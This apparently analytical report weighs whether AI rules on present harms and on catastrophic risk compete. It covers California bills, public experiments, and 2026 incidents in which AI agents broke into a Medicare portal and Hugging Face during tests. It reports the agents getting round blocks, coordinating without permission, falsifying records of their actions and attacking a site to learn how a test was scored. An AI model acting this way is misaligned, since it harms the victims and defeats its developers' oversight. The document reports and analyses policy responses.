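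### Whether separate bills remove the competition

Wiener thought that Californian legislators did not have to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risk, because they could vote for bills on both. California's later record mostly supports this view. In 2025 Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that passed SB 53 by ten votes to none, a year after her own bill on automated decisions failed. According to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026. He vetoed the other three mainly because he thought they were too broad or hard to carry out.

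Separate bills also protect each aim from opponents of the other. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed the reporting duty for frontier models and the civil-rights sections at once. A California governor who dislikes rules on discrimination can veto them without affecting SB 53.

Putting AI rules in separate bills makes it easier to sign the less burdensome ones and veto the most burdensome. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could point to more than a dozen new AI laws, which made it hard to accuse him of ignoring AI. Had Wiener's rules been in the same act as the deepfake laws, a veto would have blocked both. France, Germany and Italy faced that kind of choice in the EU in 2023, and they accepted frontier model rules they disliked in order to get the rest of the AI Act.

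Bills can also compete for political effort, even when they do not compete for space in the same text. A governor may be willing to fight the technology industry only once or twice a year. SB 1047 attracted film stars, Elon Musk and an AI-generated protest song from the Chamber of Progress, and Newsom said it had "created its own weather system". This fight may have used up support or attention that AB 2930 needed, which would fit the original distraction claim. It is equally possible that AB 2930 would have failed in a year without such a fight, since business groups also defeated SB 7 in 2025, when the frontier bill was mild and passed the Senate by 37 votes to none.

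## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and officials' responses

Zoe Lofgren opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because she thought nobody had demonstrated the dangers it addressed. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The break-ins were present harms, because they had identifiable victims, but they were also small cases of loss of control, one of the two routes to catastrophe. Officials therefore had to decide how to classify them.

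### Three break-ins

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister gave to parliament in November. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

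In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, again during a test. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the research organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April.

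Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of these break-ins, and other data breaches have affected far more people. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several in Australia, including one at the insurer Medibank that exposed the data of about 9.7 million customers, and one at the prescription service MediSecure that affected 12.9 million people and helped push the company into administration. The Medicare break-in was trivial by that measure, but how long it went unnoticed is more worrying. OpenAI found it only in August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of it from an email OpenAI sent on 10 September.

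### How Australian officials described the Medicare case

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" but stressed that the portal did not hold sensitive information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor". Both men reassured the public about privacy and treated the event mainly as a security failure, which OpenAI had made worse by reporting it late. But Albanese also said that the agent had met several blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which fairly describes losing control of a machine. The government set up a taskforce, and Marles wanted it to examine whether the law was still "fit for purpose" as AI became more capable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

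Before the announcement, civil servants had treated the break-in as routine. Services Australia rated its impact as "low", and officials told their minister that it had no regulatory implications. On 19 September one of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security said it had not, because it had first worked on the problem "from a cyber incident perspective". The institute heard about the break-in that day, nine days after OpenAI's email.

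That was a sensible way to secure a website, and the agency had already taken the portal offline. But it meant the government's AI safety specialists were among the last to hear that an AI system had escaped its developer's control. The label officials choose can therefore determine who investigates and how the public understands the event.

In October a joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare break-in "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" but admitted that the company should have told the victims much sooner. He also agreed that it might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide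 about incidents involving its agents.

Most of this questioning concerned security and disclosure. Kwon himself raised a more serious possibility that others might use agents to do deliberately what OpenAI's had done by accident. The committee also seems to have taken the wider danger seriously, because on 12 October it wrote to Albanese recommending binding safety duties for companies that build frontier models.

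### Senators, consumer law and a voluntary accord

American senators were quicker to talk about catastrophe. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and sent the company 16 detailed questions. MeriTalk reports that he cited researchers' warnings about existential threats and also asked about immediate risks to critical infrastructure.

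Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. This went further than METR's assessment, which did not establish when the company found out. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment was limited and gave that as a reason for demanding more documents.

Other members of Congress drew different conclusions. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. An attack on one company is weak support for such a broad ban, though Sanders also relied on AI executives' admissions that they do not fully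 understand their own technology.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treated AI safety as a consumer matter. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether the break-ins prompted the investigation, which began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

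In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies for documents about their security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about their privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws. Officials may have chosen this approach simply because these are the laws they can enforce. The FTC could act against a company that told customers its agents were safe when it knew they weren't. It is much less clear that consumer law would let the agency stop a company from testing a dangerous agent that no consumer has used.

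President Trump's position was harder to interpret. In September he called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with several of those dangers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- each company monitors its models during training and deployment;
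- an internal team checks that the monitoring works;
- an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again;
- a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, whose signatories promised to monitor models for "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and, in the same sentence, to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord therefore addressed both catastrophic misuse and the summer's break-ins. None of its four layers is about discrimination or deepfakes, so it was not an example of officials putting present harms ahead of catastrophic risk.

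But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally" binding, and the signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. They also did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an undemanding evaluator, and no official would have the power to object.

### Does the line between present and speculative harm move?

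In 2024 there was little to show a legislator who asked for demonstrable evidence that AI agents could escape control. The evidence is now quite specific. Agents got around restrictions, coordinated without permission and sometimes falsified records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though it described this as small-scale. The developer of the Medicare agent took about two months to notice the break-in.

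These facts support some rules on frontier models, even for an official who thinks extinction is impossible. If agents escape during tests, developers need to secure the tests. Someone outside the company should also check when developers notice late and victims do not notice at all, and the company should have to report what it finds. Such rules now meet Lofgren's standard that policy should follow demonstrable risks, so anyone who still opposes them needs a different argument, such as cost.

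The break-ins are weaker evidence about catastrophe. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored, and did not find that they were trying to hurt people. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so its behaviour doesn't show what a product on sale would do. The damage was far below the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that SB 1047 would have counted as critical harm.

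The incidents also provide almost no evidence about engineered epidemics, the most common example of catastrophic misuse. In late September Bill Gates, talking about people with bad intentions, said that AI was powerful enough "to drive events that cause a billion deaths" (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). He may be right, but an agent reading file names on a statistics server isn't evidence that he is. An official who insists on a precedent now has one for loss of control over agents, but still not for an AI-assisted attack that kills large numbers of people.

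### Were these ordinary security failures?

A sceptical official could reply that bad security explains all of this. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the government responded in the usual way, by taking it offline and planning to move its data to a better-protected site. Australia's cyber intelligence agency had already warned other departments that frontier AI was cutting the time attackers needed from days to hours, and had told them to replace or isolate old systems. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* interprets that advice as treating AI as something that worsens existing weaknesses rather than a wholly new kind of risk. If the government had followed the advice everywhere, the agent might have failed.

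This explanation accounts better for how the agent got in than for what happened afterwards, because existing law gave officials little to use against OpenAI. Australian law forbids people to break into computers, and Marles said at first that the case raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news report, states that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't prove the conduct was legal, so the question remains partly open.

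The difficulty is probably proving intent. Someone who hacks a government website can hardly claim it was an accident, but OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that nobody should escape responsibility by claiming not to have known that the computer was dangerous. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would presumably let prosecutors charge a company without proving that it intended the break-in.

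Existing law also let the companies decide whether to tell their victims. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian committee and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a British parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. EU officials could already demand information from both companies under the AI Act.

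Ordinary security and new rules for developers are compatible, and each fills gaps in the other. Better passwords and newer servers protect one potential victim at a time, but only the developer can stop the same agent from moving on to many other websites.

### Australia's policy before and after

In 2024 Australia's government promised mandatory guardrails for "high-risk AI systems". According to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*, it abandoned them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose instead to update existing laws, write guidance and set up the AI Safety Institute. The plan emphasised investment and wider use of AI. There is no sign that ministers retreated from regulation to concentrate on present harms.

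The government returned to binding rules before it knew about the Medicare break-in. On 15 July 2026, Albanese promised mandatory national standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*. The standards would make large data centres pay for their own power and water connections, and would protect artists whose work companies use for training. He proposed no safety duties for the developers of frontier models, and said it was not his goal "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

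Six of his ministers and assistant ministers, including Rowland and Wells, published a separate list of safety priorities in July. *AI Consumer safety priorities* proposed a legal duty of care for AI companies, stronger privacy law, safety at work, protection against unfair pricing, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. Almost all of this concerned present harms, though the ministers also mentioned that the AI Safety Institute was testing frontier systems. They did not use these priorities as a reason to reject rules on frontier models, so the list isn't evidence that attention to present harms displaced attention to catastrophic risk.

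On 10 November Albanese announced such rules. Under the plan, as described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies operating in Australia would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt to new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The security duty would apply at every stage of development, including testing, when all three break-ins happened. The plan is stricter than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audits.

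The Medicare break-in probably explains much of this change, but not all of it. Ministers announced the new safety duties on the same day as the findings of the taskforce's review, and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. But they had already decided to legislate, and could add the duties to the standards they were preparing. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure had also made AI agents a public issue before the announcement. The parliamentary committee, whose advice the government also cited, existed before anyone in Canberra knew about the break-in. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the committee's original remit focused on productivity and barriers to adopting AI, but included deepfakes and cyber security.

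Albanese said in November that the law "needs to get ahead of" a fast-changing world. A government is unlikely to create a regulator only because someone read a few file names, so his ministers must have been responding partly to what a more capable agent might do. By then they were treating the break-in as a warning as well as a security problem, though they had not called it a sign of catastrophe.

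Officials continued their work on present harms while pursuing the new duties. Rules requiring more openness about automated decisions were still due to start on 10 December, and copyright remained under discussion. If the bill passes in 2027 as planned, it will add the new duties to that work.

The law's effect will depend on details such as which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report one. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline are both shorter than that, but an Australian deadline would help only if it covered incidents as minor as this one.

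## Evidence on whether concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other

Some governments have acted on both present harms and catastrophic risk, while others have dropped one. No single case can show whether concern about one kind of harm generally reduces concern about the other, because every decision had several causes. Researchers have therefore studied searches and grants and, most usefully, run experiments on the public. The experiments suggest that warnings of extinction do not make people care less about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether warnings about present harms make people care less about catastrophic risk, or on officials, who have to divide their time and staff between the two.

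### What the distraction argument assumes

Critics usually state the distraction claim in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to know what evidence would count against it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from the critics' articles as an argument with two premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

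- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives come to dominate the public debate on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

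The philosophers found little evidence that talk of existential risk causes any of the four effects. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, since it attracted investors and alarmed scientists at the same time. Executives already had power over technology policy, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brand. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures of people, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the pictures "unacceptable". Among political leaders, Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

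The second premise fails as a general rule because it assumes that attention to one problem always takes attention from the other. A politician alarmed by talk of extinction might regulate AI sooner and cover discrimination in the same law. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is still possible. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might spend months removing prejudiced text from its training data, and someone worried about loss of control might consider that work a waste of time.

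The second premise is stronger for some of the four effects than for others. More investment could help or hurt the people whom AI treats unfairly. But if political leaders did spend their legislative time on future AI, they would have less for present harms, so the question is whether they did. In February 2025, a month after the paper appeared, the British government removed bias from its AI institute's remit and said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks. The decision concerned an institute, not a bill, but it is close to the fourth effect. The philosophers' verdict that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported" was fair when they wrote it but is now slightly too strong. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

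### Bills, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence that present harms had not lost attention came partly from data that Erich Grunewald published in December 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people who worried about catastrophe. He had noticed that both sides made confident claims about whether concern about one kind of harm reduced concern about the other, but that hardly anyone had looked for evidence.

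Grunewald's first evidence came from policy. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, which one would have expected it to neglect if fear of extinction was crowding out other concerns. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as weaker evidence for the other side, because global dangers are a natural topic for an international meeting.

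Grunewald then examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards. People search more for all AI topics when AI is in the news, so searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias could rise together even if one was drawing attention from the other. He used a statistical model to remove the influence of general interest in AI, but had to assume that the other influences on the two sets of searches were unrelated.

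On that assumption, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Of the 14 topics he tested, two showed a statistically significant fall, two showed a statistically significant rise, and ten showed no clear effect.

Grunewald admitted that the assumption is doubtful. For example, artists' lawsuits against AI companies could have increased searches for copyright just as the extinction story was fading, and this would have looked like distraction in the model's results. The largest rise was in searches for Emily Bender, who had publicly attacked the extinction warnings. People who looked her up were following that dispute, which is not the same as caring about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

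In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction risk from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, also received more per year than before. So these organisations did not lose their funders as soon as extinction risk became front-page news. But foundations plan grants months in advance, and they might have given even more if extinction risk had not been in the news. Private grants are also weak evidence about government budgets.

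Grunewald's data cover only the first months of the dispute. They are evidence against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but a slower decline would not have shown up in them.

### Three experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, or recorded them in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

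In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants rated possible harms in up to three ways:

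- capability, or how likely AI was to cause the harm or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how probable the harm was within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the harm would be if it happened.

Study 1 measured only capability. The researchers then realised that people's answers might be mixing likelihood with impact, so they measured likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and added capability in Study 3.

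The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Study 3 also used a ten-point scale, and those ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

If the distraction claim is correct, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

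| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all the effects were zero, about three would have unadjusted P values below 0.05 by chance.

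Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only one that is clearly different from zero. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. This may be partly because the control group had read nothing, and any alarming story about AI might make people warier of AI in general.

The 0.42-point fall on the impact question in Study 2 is the best evidence for the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the impact question is the closest measure of how much a harm matters to people. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well think a biased loan decision is minor by comparison. But Study 3 repeated the question with more participants and found a small rise that could easily be chance. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British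 and all of those in Study 3 were American, so the two countries might differ, but the simpler explanation is that the fall was a fluke.

Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. The ratings support this less well. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that participants mainly thought existential harm was less likely, and a person can worry a great deal about something unlikely. Participants in Study 3 gave both kinds of harm about the same score for impact, although existential harm could end humanity. The scale stopped at ten, so it couldn't record that one outcome is millions of times worse than another.

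Five headlines are also a weak influence compared with months of news. Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A commenter on the blog post suggested that the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in the subject, because committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns. If so, the result may not apply to the specialists who advise governments.

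### The effect in the other direction

People who want measures against catastrophe have the opposite worry, that talk of bias and deepfakes reduces concern about catastrophic risk. The experiments could test this too, because one group read only about immediate risks. However, Hoes and Gilardi's article does not include a number for how much those headlines changed concern about existential risk. They plot each group's average ratings in Study 3 but discuss only the effect of the existential headlines. Their appendix covers the preregistered hypotheses in more detail and may contain the number, and other researchers could calculate it from the publicly archived data.

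The effect may not be the same in both directions. Another reader of the blog post argued that people who fear extinction often want to halt AI development, which would also limit many present harms, whereas people who think bias is the real problem may want to fix the bias and let development continue. A halt would prevent new harms from more capable models, but it wouldn't prevent wrongful arrests based on software the police already own. The argument is also about which policies people choose, and it doesn't show that hearing about bias makes anyone less afraid of catastrophe.

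*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* describes another way one concern could harm the other. According to the post, the Trump administration and many people in Congress so disliked AI ethics, the field that studies bias and similar harms, that they became hostile to the word "safety" as well, which made it hard to get them to listen to warnings of catastrophe. This harm would come from association, so it could happen even if everyone had plenty of time for both concerns. The post offers no data, but the claim fits some of what happened in Washington, where Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for frontier models together with the civil-rights sections. It fits less well with the Commerce Department's decision to keep the renamed AI institute working on weapons and cyberattacks.

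### Messages about jobs and children

If concern about present harms does not reduce concern about catastrophe, campaigners might use one to build support for action on the other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommended this. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They took the danger of extinction seriously and wanted to know which messages would make people demand regulation.

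One study tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests three psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. For example, a parent can easily imagine losing a child who confided in a chatbot, but not a takeover by machines.

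Search data seem to support the paper's advice. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. This was one episode, and it shows that the stories made people curious about regulation, but it doesn't show which rules they wanted.

The result is compatible with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can persuade someone that AI might cause extinction without making them write to their representative. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, participants ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The ranking may have changed since then,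 because AI agents broke into Medicare and Hugging Face a year later.

The proposed strategy relies on an unproven assumption that people who become active over jobs or children will create political demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A legislature could instead meet those people's specific demands and do nothing more. California did something like this in 2026, when it required audits of companion chatbots for child safety but left audits for catastrophic risk voluntary. A campaign about children could still help if its supporters wanted a regulator with wide powers, because officials could later use the same powers on frontier models.

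### Officials with limited time and staff

An official's priorities can differ from the public's. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. In that case, experiments on voters are a weak guide to what a government will do, because few voters are pressing it to act.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, made the distraction claim about institutions. They argued that the Bletchley summit and the G7's talks on AI had prioritised speculative catastrophes, leaving a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. Most of the authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, which was one of the government's partners for the events before Bletchley. Their paper appeared ten months before Hoes and Gilardi's,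 so it does not respond to the experiments. The experiments would not refute its argument, though, because summit organisers can leave discrimination off an agenda even if every voter is worried about it.

An institution can also define a risk by what it stands to lose. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of a company whose software for screening job applicants makes racially biased recommendations. Policymakers might see a threat to people's rights, while the company might worry mainly about its reputation. Although the company has noticed the harm, its response may protect the company more than the applicants.

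The paper is better evidence that present harms are numerous than that governments neglect them. It reviews 167 works, most of them academic papers, and sorts the risks and harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Measuring a visibility gap would also require counting what governments discussed, funded or regulated, and comparing that with the harms in the review. The agenda of the Bletchley summit would not be enough, because the EU was negotiating a law mostly about present harms at the same time.

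Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compared the two papers in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They concluded that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. This seems right, because the people in the experiments never had to give anything up. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a minister has to divide limited time between them.

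Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors who investigate discrimination, and alarming news leads it to start examining dangerous models too. If the treasury pays for ten more people, the work on discrimination can continue as before. If the treasury refuses, the head of the agency might move ten of the existing inspectors. A survey of the inspectors could find the same level of concern about discrimination in both cases, even though half of the work on it would have stopped in the second. The same could happen in reverse if staff who test models for dangerous capabilities were moved to a deepfake unit.

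Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave a reason to expect such losses. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up concentrating on the same thing. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics lose attention. A parliament that spends a week on AI catastrophe may take the time from algorithmic bias or from a topic unrelated to AI, such as fisheries.

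Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent sceptic of claims about AI, once believed the distraction claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his public admission that he was wrong. He thinks that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby governments have been distracted. He says that since Biden's executive order, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. His opinion carries some weight because he changed his mind, and did so more than a year before the experiments came out. But he was describing campaigners, and a coalition can get its demands into an executive order without securing the staff to carry them out.

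*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of these officials from 2022 and 2023. Repeated surveys can show whether officials' worries about different harms rise and fall together, though worries about all of them might rise because ChatGPT was in the news. Local officials have more influence over the software their police and benefits offices use than over the testing of frontier models. Like the public, officials answering an opinion survey can rate every harm as important.

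A more useful experiment would have legislators or their staff read a briefing on either present harms or catastrophic risk, then divide a fixed budget between the two. Researchers could also count hearings, staff and spending before and after a sudden news event, such as the extinction statement or the attack on Hugging Face. They would have to count the rest of the government's work too, to see whether the time spent on one kind of AI harm came from the other or from work unrelated to AI.
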